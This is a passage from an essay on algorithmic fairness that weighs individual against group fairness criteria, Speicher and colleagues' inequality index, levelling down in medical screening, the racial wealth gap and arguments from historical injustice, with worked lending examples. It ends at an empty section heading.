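Hedden's argument works only if we agree that the coin predictor is fair. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, give a formal argument that doesn't depend on that judgement. They start with what people deserve. In a criminal trial, the innocent deserve acquittal and the guilty deserve conviction, and any trait other than guilt or innocence is morally arbitrary. A court is then fair to groups if people who deserve the same verdict have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their arbitrary traits.

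Now suppose a court makes mistakes but is deterministic, so that the same facts always lead to the same verdict. It tries 100 innocent people and convicts ten. Some set of facts led to each wrongful conviction, perhaps a missing alibi and a mistaken witness. If we sort the 100 by whether facts sufficient for conviction were present, the court convicted everyone in one group and nobody in the other, though all were innocent. The facts that separate the groups are morally arbitrary by definition, because guilt is not one of them. If the court's only mistakes were wrongful acquittals, the same argument would apply to the guilty.

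So a deterministic court can be fair to every arbitrary group only if it never makes a mistake or if it gives everyone the same verdict. A court that tossed coins would also be fair in this sense, but like the coin-tossing bank clerk, it would ignore what people deserve.

One might object that the evidence isn't arbitrary, because people with evidence against them are more likely to be guilty. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex might also correlate with guilt, yet most people would still think it unfair to convict someone for being a man. Their reply shows that a correlation with guilt isn't enough to make a criterion acceptable, but it doesn't show that relying on witnesses is as bad as relying on sex. They leave it to philosophers to explain the difference.

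An individualist can conclude from Cangiotti and Loi's result that courts should simply minimise undeserved verdicts and ignore groups. Cangiotti and Loi prefer to conclude that we need a separate theory of why some groups matter, since a theory of what people deserve doesn't distinguish grouping people by sex from grouping them by whether they have an alibi. Young's account of social position could provide one. The result also supports the individualist only in part, because Cangiotti and Loi count a single person as a group, so the standard that no imperfect deterministic court can meet already protects individuals.

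### Who decides who is similar?

Dwork and colleagues' condition has no definite requirements until someone sets the distances between people. Ben-David and colleagues say that it "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions to whoever sets them. Dwork and colleagues call setting the distances one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and they expect any real measure to be society's best current approximation. They note that lenders and universities already use rough measures, such as credit scores. However, if exclusion has lowered group B's credit scores, a distance based on those scores will put B's applicants far from A's, and the condition will allow the lender to treat them very differently.

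Dwork and colleagues also suggest that machine learning could produce part of the measure. An algorithm might find the traits that best predict repayment and treat people who share them as similar. Eva sees a regress here, because we would need to know that this second algorithm was fair before using it to judge the first. He adds that several models often predict equally well from different traits. One might rely on income and savings and another on job history and rent, so they would class different people as similar. Dwork and colleagues also suggest letting people choose how to compare themselves with others, but Eva does not think this would help much. A member of a minority who is optimistic about race relations might pick a measure that can't detect racial bias, and the algorithm would then count as fair to that person.

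Human judges could supply the distances instead. Several research groups have tried to learn measures from people's judgements about who is similar, on the theory that people recognise unfairness when they see it. Fleisher thinks this is promising but risky. Averaging over many judges would reduce random errors, but biases that most judges share, including unconscious ones, would remain and become part of the measure.

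Fleisher's deeper objection is that nobody can build the measure without first deciding what is fair. He compares two universities that use race in admissions. The first trains a system on its past decisions, and the system learns to prefer white applicants. This preference helps it pick students who will succeed, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and they have less access to test preparation. It might treat a black applicant with 1250 points as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can build a measure under which it treats similar people similarly. Most people would judge the two policies very differently, but we can't tell which is fair from the idea of similarity alone. Fleisher concludes that the condition can't define fairness.

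Fleisher also argues that for some tasks no accurate measure exists. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. An admissions committee can't decide between them. When Claire retakes the test and gains 20 points, the committee still can't decide, although her application is now clearly better. Fleisher infers that Bridget is as far from an ideal applicant as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is after it. But Claire has moved closer to the ideal, so no set of numbers can represent these distances consistently.

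This is the least convincing of his objections. If the committee's values have no common scale, its indecision doesn't show that the two women are equally far from the ideal. The condition also requires a measure of how alike people are, which differs from a ranking of how good they are. Dwork and colleagues make this distinction themselves for distances that combine several traits. A university could place Bridget and both versions of Claire close together and give them all nearly the same chance. It would still have to decide how to weigh charity work against a science prize, so part of the difficulty remains.

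### Treating everyone equally badly

Even with a perfect measure of similarity, a decision-maker can treat similar people similarly and still treat them terribly. In one of Fleisher's examples, a university's system rejects every applicant. Similar applicants get the same result, but those who could have succeeded have good reason to complain. In another, the makers of a risk score like COMPAS raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between scores stay the same, but every defendant now looks more dangerous.

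Whether these cases refute the condition depends on what fairness is. Ben-David and colleagues hold that fairness is always a comparison between people. On their account, rejecting everyone may be wrong, but it isn't unfair, because nobody does worse than anyone else. Fleisher finds a reply of this kind unpersuasive because if a rejected applicant called the treatment unfair, we wouldn't tell them they had used the wrong word. He adds that if the reply succeeded, it would make fairness less important, because a decision could be perfectly fair and still clearly impermissible.

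Dwork and colleagues describe a problem that arises even if fairness is purely comparative. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else have low credit scores. The similarity measure places people with low scores close together and far from people with high scores. A lender that dislikes the minority can show everyone with a low score an insulting advertisement designed to drive them away. This treats similar people alike, yet the lender loses 90% of the minority and only 10% of its other customers, so the discrimination is visible only when the groups are compared.

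Fleisher still recommends the method as one tool among several, to be used together with group criteria. He thinks that a clear violation is evidence of unfairness and that meeting the condition is some evidence of fairness, though an unexpected gap between groups can outweigh it.

### Binns on the apparent conflict

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two approaches rest on compatible principles, which would make it easier to use both. People usually associate individual fairness with consistency, and group fairness with egalitarianism, the idea that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. Binns argues that each approach can serve either principle. Consistency requires a view about which differences between people matter, and egalitarianism can supply one. If two applicants have the same exam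 score but one took the exam in a second language, an egalitarian might consider that applicant better qualified and could include this difference when measuring the distance between them.

Binns's main example is a college that admits a smaller share of group A than of group B. Suppose the admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from A on the SAT, the American admissions test, by an average of 100 points, and that this explains most of the gap. The panel could require equal admission rates. Or it could treat an applicant from A with 1500 points as similar to one from B with 1600, and apply the individual condition. Both policies correct for the same injustice. If the panel instead attributed the gap to free choices, it would have no such reason to add the points or equalise the rates. In his view, an apparent clash between individual and group fairness usually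 comes from unstated disagreement about what caused the gap.

Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. Some legal thinkers hold that decision-makers should judge each case on its own facts, without generalising from earlier ones. But a system that satisfies the similarity condition still gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features, and uses no other information about them. Binns calls this a kind of generalisation about very small groups.

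He is persuasive about principles, but the two policies in his example can still affect different people. The 100 points make up for the average adversity in A, so an applicant from A with rich parents and a private tutor gets them too, while one who faced twice the average adversity gets only half of what they would need. Equal admission rates don't determine which members of A get in. A panel that cared about individuals would ask how much adversity each applicant faced, and would need group averages only where it couldn't find out.

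### When a decision rule can satisfy both

Dwork and colleagues proved that when the similarity condition holds, the largest possible gap between two groups' approval rates is the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. The condition therefore allows a larger gap the more the groups differ, and guarantees something close to statistical parity only when they are nearly alike.

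In the earlier lending example, 60 of A's 100 applicants would repay, as would 30 of B's 100. Suppose the distance between two people is 0 if both would repay or both would default, and 1 otherwise. To make B match A, 30 of B's members would have to move from defaulting to repaying, a distance of 1 each, so the earthmover distance is 0.3. Approval rates can therefore differ by at most 30 percentage points. The lender that approves exactly the applicants who would repay reaches that limit, approving 60% of A and 30% of B.

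With these distances, the individual condition implies equalised odds, because all repayers must have the same chance of approval, p, and all defaulters the same chance, q. Adding statistical parity therefore leads to the same conflict that Bargh and colleagues found. Equal approval rates require 0.6p + 0.4q = 0.3p + 0.7q, which holds only if p = q, so everyone would have the same chance of approval whether or not they would repay.

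Dwork and colleagues suggest two ways to reach parity without a lottery. One is to enforce the condition strictly within each group but only on average between groups, which still prevents a firm from deliberately choosing the wrong members of a minority. The other is to change the distances so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other, on the ground that the original measure misses potential that people had no chance to develop.

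Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, ask when the two standards fit together if predictions must also be as accurate as possible. This rules out lotteries and other useless solutions. They study corrections that adjust a model's predictions after training, and they get different answers for two versions of individual fairness:

- The strict version limits the difference between two people's results to a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Under mild assumptions, it conflicts with the most accurate way of achieving statistical parity unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. It also conflicts with every partial correction that makes the best available trade-off between accuracy and parity.
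- The looser version requires only that people closer than some distance ε get results within some margin δ of each other. This can be compatible with full parity. Where it isn't, some of the best partial corrections still satisfy it, provided that ε is smaller than δ.

The difference arises because an accurate correction for parity has to treat the groups differently. Two people with the same original prediction but from different groups may end up with different results. The strict version forbids any gap between their results because the distance between the two people is zero, while the looser version permits a gap smaller than δ.

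This doesn't contradict Binns, because Xu and Strohmer take the measure of similarity as given, while Binns's panel revises it. If adding 100 points to group A's scores gives both groups the same distribution, a rule based only on the adjusted scores will admit equal shares of both groups and treat people with equal adjusted scores alike. This resolves the conflict only for someone who accepts that 1500 points in group A are worth 1600 in group B.

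## The case for measuring how benefits are spread over everyone

A society can have equal averages across groups and treat similar people equally while a few people own nearly everything. Anyone who objects to such a society has to look at the whole distribution of wealth across individuals. The political scientist Adolph Reed and the literary scholar Walter Benn Michaels make this objection in *The Trouble with Disparity* (Reed and Benn Michaels, 2020). They agree that racism is real and that black Americans own far less than white Americans on average. But they think a movement that aims only to close racial gaps has replaced equality with "proportional inequality", in which every race has its proportionate share of rich and poor people.

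The longer version of *The Trouble with Disparity* gives an extreme hypothetical case in which 1% of the population controls 90% of the resources, and that 1% is 13% black, 14% Hispanic and half female. Someone who judged a society only by group proportions would have to call this one just.

Among personal care aides, home health aides and nursing assistants, white non-Hispanic men had a median wage of $14.42 an hour and black women $12.84. Closing this gap would give the women another $1.58 an hour. Reed and Benn Michaels accept that the gap is unjust, but they consider anyone earning less than $20 an hour to be in a precarious position. Comparing care workers with each other also leaves out the gap between all of them and the companies' owners.

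The sociologist Robert Manduca provides evidence that overall inequality can cancel out a group's progress. Between 1968 and 2016, median black income in the United States rose from the 25th to the 35th percentile of the national distribution. But as a share of the national average, it fell from 55% to 48%, because incomes at the top grew so much.

Reed and Benn Michaels go further and argue that focusing on racial gaps helps justify inequality, since rich people can support that focus without giving up any money. Income figures can't establish this claim about political effects. The sociologist Rogers Brubaker, quoted in *This Truncated Notion of Social Justice* (2020), is more moderate. He distinguishes how unequal the rewards of different positions are from how well each group is represented in them, and he thinks both matter. Group criteria for hiring or lending deal only with representation.

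### Where the racial wealth gap lies

Closing every racial gap would not necessarily reduce overall inequality. Aladangady and Forde (2021), in *Wealth Inequality and the Racial Wealth Gap*, imagined a United States in which each race made up the same share of households at every level of wealth. They kept the overall distribution as it was in 2019, so the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all households own the same amount and 1 if one household owns everything, stayed at 0.852. Black households would own more than five times as much as they do now, but the poorest half of the country would still own only 1.5% of the wealth. White households in the poorest quarter would lose an average of 13% of their wealth.

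Aladangady and Forde assumed that overall inequality would stay fixed, so their exercise shows that racial equality and extreme inequality can coexist. It does not show that achieving racial equality would leave overall inequality unchanged. Taxing the richest households to raise the wealth of poor black families, for example, would reduce both racial and overall inequality. Conversely, if every household owned its racial group's average wealth, the gaps between the races would remain, but the Gini coefficient would be only about 0.21, based on the wealth shares they report.

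Reed and Benn Michaels rely on a calculation by Matt Bruenig, published in 2020 by the People's Policy Project, a think tank. White households had an average wealth of $900,600 at the time. Bruenig asked how much of the gap in average wealth between white and black households would remain if the poorer black households had the same average wealth as white households in the corresponding part of the white wealth distribution.

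| | Average black wealth | Gap to the white average | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual figures | $140,000 | $760,600 | 100% |
| After equalising the poorest 50% | $163,100 | $737,500 | 97% |
| After equalising the poorest 90% | $311,100 | $589,500 | 77.5% |

More than three-quarters of the gap therefore lies between the richest tenth of white households and the richest tenth of black households. This mostly reflects how concentrated wealth is, since the richest tenth of white households own about 75% of all white wealth. If every black household owned, say, 15% of what the white household at the same rank owned, the richest tenth would still account for 75% of the dollar gap, even though black households at every level would be proportionally just as far behind.

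Percentages of the total gap are also a poor measure of how much the money would matter to the people who got it. Equalising the poorest half would remove only 3% of the gap, but it would give black households in that half, many of which own almost nothing, an average of about $46,000.

The racial wealth gap is also large at the median. In 2022, white families' mean wealth was about 6.5 times that of black families ($1,367,170 against $211,450), and their median wealth was 6.3 times as high ($285,010 against $44,890), according to the Federal Reserve's *Greater Wealth, Greater Uncertainty* (2023). The gap at the median has since grown. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) reports 2025 medians of $332,100 and $36,800, a ratio of nine to one. So although the upper classes account for most of the gap in dollars, black families in the middle are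 far behind too.

The wealthiest American families are still disproportionately white. Schuster and Ciurczak (2024), in *A race/class analysis of the wealth distribution*, found 161 white families for every black family among those with more than $5 million in wealth, although white households outnumber black ones only about four to one. They also found that 58% of families with less than $50,000 are white. They believe Americans who see poverty as a minority problem are less willing to support programmes that would help poor people of every race.

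People draw opposite policy conclusions from this concentration. Bruenig wants to redistribute from the rich to the lower and working classes of all races. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Resurrecting the Promise of 40 Acres* points out that households above the white median hold 97% of white wealth. It concludes that reparations should close the racial gap in mean wealth, because closing the median gap would leave most of the mean gap in place. The economist William Darity also prefers the mean, according to a report by RAND, a research organisation, which puts the 2019 gap at $164,000 at the median and $840,000 at the mean. These writers largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether the main injustice is that white families own so much more than black families or that rich families own so much more than everyone else.

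### An inequality index for algorithms

The generalised entropy indices, a family of measures from economics, split exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them, which the Gini coefficient doesn't. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) applied these indices to algorithmic decisions in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*. They wanted to measure how unfair a system is, because a yes-or-no test doesn't help anyone choose the least unfair of several imperfect systems.

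Their method first gives each person a number for how well the decision serves them:

benefit = prediction − true label + 1

The prediction is 1 for a favourable decision, such as a loan, and 0 for an unfavourable one. The true label is 1 if the person deserves the favourable decision, for example because they would repay, and 0 if not. A person's benefit is 1 if they get the decision they deserve, 2 if they get a loan without deserving it, and 0 if they deserve a loan but don't get one.

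The generalised entropy index then measures how unequal these numbers are. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and an average benefit of μ, it is

E = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × the sum over everyone of [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

where α is a constant other than 0 or 1 that controls how much weight large benefits get. Speicher and colleagues mostly set α to 2, which simplifies the first factor to 1/(2n). The index is 0 if everyone has the same benefit. It falls whenever a better-off person gives some benefit to a worse-off one without the two changing places. Doubling everyone's benefit, or adding an exact copy of the population, doesn't change it.

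Speicher and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier, C1, that makes decisions about ten people in three groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve approval | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Approved | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Benefits | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Average benefit | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The classifier approves 50% of every group, so it satisfies statistical parity. But it rejects two people who deserve approval and approves two who don't. The ten benefits add up to 10, for an average of 1, and their squares add up to 14. Total inequality is therefore (14 − 10)/20 = 0.2.

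We find the between-group part by assuming that everyone receives their group's average benefit. The squares add up to 2 × 1² + 4 × 1.25² + 4 × 0.75² = 10.5, which gives (10.5 − 10)/20 = 0.025. The remaining 0.175 is inequality within groups. Group 1 contributes nothing to it, group 2 contributes 0.1375 and group 3 contributes 0.0375. Someone who compared only the groups' average benefits would miss seven-eighths of the inequality in this example.

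The between-group part isn't zero, even though the approval rates are equal, because a group's average benefit equals 1 plus its approval rate minus the share of its members who deserve approval. Group 2 gets more approvals than it has deserving members, and group 3 gets fewer.

If benefit is defined as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection for everyone, the between-group part is zero exactly when statistical parity holds. If the calculation also leaves out people who don't deserve approval, the between-group part is zero exactly when equal opportunity holds. Speicher and colleagues can therefore express most of the familiar group criteria as the between-group part of some index, and the within-group part measures the inequality that each criterion leaves out.

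### Why minimising the group part can raise the total

A second classifier, C2, makes decisions about the same ten people. It approves one person in group 1, one in group 2 and three in group 3, which is exactly the number who deserve approval in each group. But only two of the five people it approves deserve it, both in group 3. The benefits are 0 and 2 in group 1; 2, 0, 1 and 1 in group 2; and 0, 2, 1 and 1 in group 3. Every group averages 1, so the between-group part is zero, but total inequality is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for C1. A lender that compared the two classifiers only on the between-group part would pick C2, which makes six mistakes, while C1 makes four.

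Proposition 3.3 in Speicher and colleagues' paper generalizes this. It compares two decision rules from the set of all rules that meet some minimum standard of accuracy. T is the rule with the lowest total inequality, with ties broken in favor of the smallest between-group part. G is any rule with the smallest between-group part in the whole set. If the between-group parts of T and G differ, then G has more inequality than T, both within groups and in total.

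G has the smallest possible between-group part, so its between-group part must be smaller than T's. If G's total were no higher than T's, we would have chosen G as T, because G would be at least as good on the total and better on the between-group part. G's total must therefore be higher. Since the total is the sum of the two parts, G's within-group part must exceed T's by more than T's between-group part exceeds G's.

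This is nearly a tautology, because minimising one part of a sum can't produce a lower total than minimising the whole sum. The proposition doesn't establish how large the difference is, so experiments are needed to find out whether it matters in practice. It also compares G only with the best possible rule. A bank's present system is unlikely to be the best possible, and reducing its between-group part may well reduce the total too.

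Conversely, someone who minimises only total inequality may accept a larger gap between groups than necessary, as a lender that preferred C1 to C2 would. The proposition therefore gives no reason to care more about the total than about the gap between groups. Such a reason has to come from a moral argument, such as the one Reed and Benn Michaels make.

### Equality, priority or enough

An inequality index measures only how far apart people are, so it can't distinguish a society where everyone is equally rich from one where everyone is equally poor. Many people who care about the whole distribution therefore use a standard other than equality. Suppose a government can choose among four arrangements for four people. Each person's benefit is measured in units of some good that can be compared between people, and 9 units are enough for a decent life.

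| Arrangement | Benefits | Inequality index | Lowest benefit | Average square root | People with 9 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 16 |
| Q | 5, 5, 8, 8 | 0.03 | 5 | 2.53 | 0 | 26 |
| R | 4, 4, 25, 25 | 0.26 | 4 | 3.50 | 2 | 58 |
| S | 0, 9, 9, 49 | 0.64 | 0 | 3.25 | 3 | 67 |

Someone who cares only about equality chooses P, although everybody is better off under Q. Maximin selects Q because the worst-off person has more there than under any alternative. But moving from Q to R would take one unit from each of two people and give the other two 17 units each. Critics of maximin think it absurd to let such small losses outweigh such large gains.

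The priority view, popularized by the philosopher Derek Parfit, gives extra weight to benefits for people who have less, without ignoring everyone else. One way to apply it is to average the square roots of people's benefits. Going from 0 to 4 units raises the square root by 2, while going from 45 to 49 raises it by only about 0.3. By this measure R is best. But a formula that gives the worst-off more weight could rank Q first, and one that gives them less could rank S first. The priority view doesn't specify which formula to use.

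The standard of a sufficient minimum is based on how many people have enough. It favours S because three people reach 9 units, although the fourth has nothing. Supporters can repair this by also counting how far people fall short. They still need to defend the threshold and explain why inequality above it doesn't matter.

Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, proposed choosing algorithms with a welfare function of the priority kind. They borrow a thought experiment from Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Someone choosing a lender's decision rule this way would not know whether they will be a good borrower with a thin file or a rich one with a long credit history. A cautious person would give up some average benefit to reduce the risk of a very bad result. Heidari and colleagues represent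 this caution by raising each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1, for example by taking its square root, before averaging. An engineer can then require a minimum level of welfare and look for the most accurate system that reaches it.

How much the thought experiment supports a particular standard depends on how cautious people would be. Rawls thought they would focus on the worst position they might end up in, which leads to something like maximin. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their average prospects, which in the table means S. A welfare function with a power between 0 and 1 lies between these views.

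### Levelling down in cancer screening

Maximin, priority and sufficiency have an advantage over strict equality because none of them counts making some people worse off while helping nobody as an improvement. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that group criteria encourage it.

They imagine a clinic using a system that predicts which patients will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white ones. Suppose 100 patients of each race will develop the disease, and the system flags 90 of those white patients and 60 of those black patients as high risk. The clinic starts by changing the label from low to high risk for the black patients about whom the system was least sure. It now flags 75 of the 100 black patients who will fall ill, but it also gives unnecessary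 scans to more people who are healthy. Eventually the clinic decides that further relabelling would cause too many false alarms.

The system still fails equal opportunity because it flags 90% of future cancer cases among white patients and 75% among black patients. The clinic can equalize the rates by relabelling white patients as low risk until the system flags only 75 of their 100 future cases. The system then misses cancers in 15 more people, and no black patient is better off. It now satisfies equal opportunity, which requires equal rates but doesn't specify what the rate should be.

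A system can reach parity by making some people worse off even if nobody intends it. Engineers usually look for the most accurate system that satisfies a criterion, and changing a group's rate reduces accuracy least when the changed labels belong to people whose classification is uncertain. Raising one group's rate a little and lowering the other's a little loses less accuracy than raising the worse rate all the way to the better one. Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular sets of fairness software, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on examples from the tools' own guides. Both reached parity by improving the results of the disadvantaged group and worsening those of the advantaged group. They also cite a study of image recognition by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced the gap by detecting fewer true cases in every group.

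Reports on such systems often hide the losses because they give only the difference between the groups. A gap that shrinks from 30 points to zero looks like progress even if the clinic misses more cancers than before. Reporting each group's rate would be an easy improvement.

The charge of levelling down holds only when the advantaged group's loss isn't needed to help anyone else. If the clinic could afford only a fixed number of scans, flagging fewer white patients would transfer scans to black patients. The same is true of jobs and university places. Mittelstadt and colleagues restrict their complaint to avoidable losses. They also admit that how many false alarms are too many is a matter of judgement. That judgement matters in the example because a clinic willing to pay for more scans could have flagged more black patients instead of fewer white patients.

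Some egalitarians would say that the equal clinic is better in one respect, because equality has value in itself, but much worse overall. They can reject the last step and still keep equality as one goal among several. The example is a serious problem only for someone who treats parity as the sole aim. Mittelstadt and colleagues think much of the field does this unintentionally, because it measures only the gap.

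Their remedy is the minimum rate mentioned earlier, such as requiring the system to detect at least 75% of future cases in every group. This applies the idea of a sufficient minimum to groups instead of individuals. The clinic then has no reason to harm white patients, though the minimum still applies only to each group's average.

### What the inequality index leaves out

Speicher and colleagues' index depends only on the benefits and not on who receives them, a property economists call anonymity. Anonymity seems right for comparing incomes, where one person's poverty matters as much as another's. But it is a weakness in a measure of fairness, and the measures in the wage example share it.

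The between-group part restores some of this information, but it weights groups by size, which can work against minorities. Suppose 70% of the defendants who won't reoffend belong to group A and 30% to group B. If a system wrongly labels 80% of those in A and 60% of those in B as high risk, the between-group inequality is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, so that the smaller group suffers more, it is only 0.04. Speicher and colleagues present the weighting as an improvement over criteria that ignore group size, but it is a drawback for someone worried about the mistreatment of minorities.

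Another weakness is that the index treats the recorded label as what a person deserves, an assumption Speicher and colleagues state openly. The lender that approves all the people who repay and nobody else therefore has an inequality of zero. All 200 applicants receive a benefit of 1, including the 70 in B who were too poor to qualify. The index doesn't capture the objection of Reed and Benn Michaels, who care about how much people have. The benefit function records only whether the lender classified people correctly, so a country with a Gini coefficient of 0.852 could have a perfectly fair lender by this standard.

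Applying the index to other decisions that the lender could make about the same 200 applicants reveals a further problem.

| Decision rule | Mistakes | Inequality index |
|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the repayers | 0 | 0 |
| Approve 45 in each group, as before | 30 | 0.075 |
| Approve everyone | 110 | 0.052 |
| Reject everyone | 90 | 0.409 |

The index scores rejecting everyone very badly, which is an advantage because a rule that treats similar people similarly can still reject them all. But approving everyone, including 110 people who will default, scores as fairer than a rule that makes 30 mistakes. This is because the index measures gaps relative to the average benefit. When the lender approves everyone, the lowest benefit is 1 and the average is 1.55, so the gaps are relatively small. They are relatively larger when the lender rejects everyone, because some people have a benefit of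 0 and the average is only 0.55.

Speicher and colleagues prove that the trade-off between accuracy and equality can be extreme. Suppose a lender can't tell 100 applicants apart, and only ten of them would repay. Rejecting everyone is correct for 90% of applicants and gives an inequality of 0.056. Approving everyone is correct for only 10% but gives an inequality of 0.012, the lowest of any rule available to the lender, including a lottery.

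This result depends on giving a benefit of 2 to people who get a loan and then default. Speicher and colleagues note that the right numbers depend on the context. For loans, 2 looks too high, because a default can leave a borrower worse off than a rejection would. Giving defaulters a low benefit would remove the reason to approve everyone. But then much of the moral judgment lies in choosing the benefit function, just as it lay in choosing the distances for individual fairness.

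A small between-group part also doesn't show that gaps between groups matter little. In Speicher and colleagues' tests on the COMPAS data, one classifier's between-group part never rose above about 0.01, while its total inequality reached almost 0.6. Much of this difference arises because the averages of only a few groups can't reflect most of the differences between individuals. Dividing people into finer groups can only raise the between-group part or leave it unchanged.

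The lender that approves exactly the applicants who repay shows how strong this effect is. People in A are twice as likely as people in B to get a loan, which most people would call a large gap. But if a loan counts as a benefit of 1 and a rejection as 0, whatever the applicant deserves, total inequality is 0.611 and the between-group part is 0.056, or 9% of the total. Because each decision is yes or no, both groups contain some people who get the full benefit and others who get none. The between-group share could reach 100% only if the lender approved everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

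Past discrimination could also have caused more than 9% of the inequality. Suppose employers shut 30 families in B out of well-paid work and left the others alone. If the children of those 30 families can't get loans today and some of their neighbours can, the index counts that difference as inequality within group B.

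## The case that parity leaves historical injustice in place

Suppose the lender responds to public pressure by approving 45 people in each group. The children of families whom employers shut out of well-paid work could still object, for three reasons. They could say that nobody has made up for the wages their parents lost. They could say that equal approval rates would be normal in a just world but may do little good in this one. Or they could say that the lender has adjusted one decision while employers, schools and landlords carry on as before. Critics of parity often treat these as a single argument, but they rest on different premises, so a person can accept one without the others.

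### What was done to whom

A claim to repair depends on who wronged whom, what the victims lost, and whether anyone has made up for the loss. An approval rate doesn't show this history because it describes a pattern at one moment.

Meeting a parity criterion can't settle the excluded families' claim, because the extra loans may go to other people. Suppose the neighbours of the 30 families in B whom employers excluded suffered nothing similar. When the lender raises approvals in B from 30 to 45, all 15 extra loans could go to the neighbours' children. The rates would be equal, and the excluded families would have received nothing. Settling the claim doesn't guarantee parity either. Even if the employers paid those families everything they lost, with interest, B's approval rate might still be lower than A's because its applicants were younger.

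The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues, however, that present demands of justice can sometimes override those arising from a past wrong, a view that Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, calls the supersession thesis. In Waldron's best-known example, several groups on a dry plain each hold a waterhole, and there is enough water for everyone. One group forces its way into another's waterhole. This is unjust, but when a drought dries up all the other waterholes, the intruders become entitled to share the last one. Waldron applies the idea to land that white settlers wrongfully took from the Maori in New Zealand. The claims of everyone now alive to a just share of resources may override the claim to have the land back.

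Critics have tried to limit this argument. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that unjustly produced distributions of property can become just in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. Harrison, in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, argues that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to get a thing back without defeating a claim to amends. The intruders at the waterhole may be entitled to stay and still owe the owners something for the years before the drought. Similarly, nobody can give B's parents the careers they would have had, but their employers may still owe them compensation.

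Waldron's thesis also gives little support for dismissing the complaint about lending. A past wrong is superseded only if the present arrangement is just on its own terms, and it is hard to call an arrangement just when a group gets half as many loans because employers excluded its members' parents.

The political theorist Alasia Nuti questions whether such injustices are past at all. *Injustice and the Reproduction of History* (2019) describes unjust history as "newly reproduced" in the present, often in a changed form. Its main case is women in societies whose laws now treat the sexes equally. Demir (2019), in *Book Review*, explains that Nuti treats women as a "historical-structural group", meaning that past injustices against them still affect the present. The same reasoning applies to the lender. Employers may have stopped excluding B a generation ago, but the parents' low pay left their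 children with small savings and thin credit files, and the lender now asks about both. If the exclusion is continuing by other means, new circumstances cannot have superseded it, because it has not ended.

This reply requires showing that the old wrong is still producing the gap, which is a causal claim that approval figures can't establish. An account centred on how injustice is reproduced is also less useful for wrongs whose effects have not lasted. If B's applicants had recovered by luck and 60 of them would now repay, the employers would still owe their parents the lost wages.

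### Borrowing from a just world

The second argument concerns method. In what political philosophers call ideal theory, one first describes a perfectly just society and then judges actual societies by their distance from it. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most work on fair algorithms does this on a small scale. Researchers pick an ideal, such as that group membership should make no difference to decisions. They then measure how far an algorithm is from that ideal and adjust it to reduce the distance.

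Copying one feature of a just world may not bring us closer to it. If nobody had excluded B's parents, perhaps 60 applicants in each group would repay, and an accurate lender would approve all 60. Approval rates would be equal because the groups were equally able to repay. A lender that moves to 45 approvals in each group equalizes the rates but not the ability to repay, so 15 borrowers in B default. Fazelpour and Lipton take a similar example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A perfectly just society might have no race-conscious policies, but it doesn't follow that abolishing affirmative action today would make an unjust society more just.

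Measuring the distance also does not show what caused it. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two gaps in American higher education that statistical parity treats alike. Discrimination helped produce the gap between white and black students, whereas the gap favouring east Asian students over white students arose despite discrimination against east Asian students.

Ideal theorists also often assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires. That makes it hard to work out what a lender owes when employers and schools have failed in their duties. If discrimination at school leads to worse jobs, and worse jobs lead to missed payments, we can't tell from unequal approval rates how much of the gap the lender should be held responsible for.

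In *Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World*, Herington (2020) raises a related objection to the three most popular families of fairness measures, which include statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Herington argues that they all rest on assumptions about the causes behind the data, and that these assumptions fail when the model omits historical injustice or continuing oppression. For instance, the baseline of equalised odds is reasonable only if everyone had a fair chance to become a good borrower, and many people in B did not.

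Fazelpour and Lipton also worry about the practical effects. The hiring platform Pymetrics relied on statistical parity alone when it described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". A firm that can cite such a claim has less reason to ask why its applicants differ.

This argument refutes the inference from "a just world would have equal rates" to "we should impose equal rates now". Someone could still support equal rates for another reason, such as that more lending in B would raise incomes there. We can also accept the argument without giving up ideals. Fazelpour and Lipton follow Anderson in treating ideals as hypotheses about what would solve a problem, and revising them if they fail. A lender could try equal approval rates as a hypothesis of this kind, and stop if the extra borrowers ended up worse off.

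### One decision and the institutions around it

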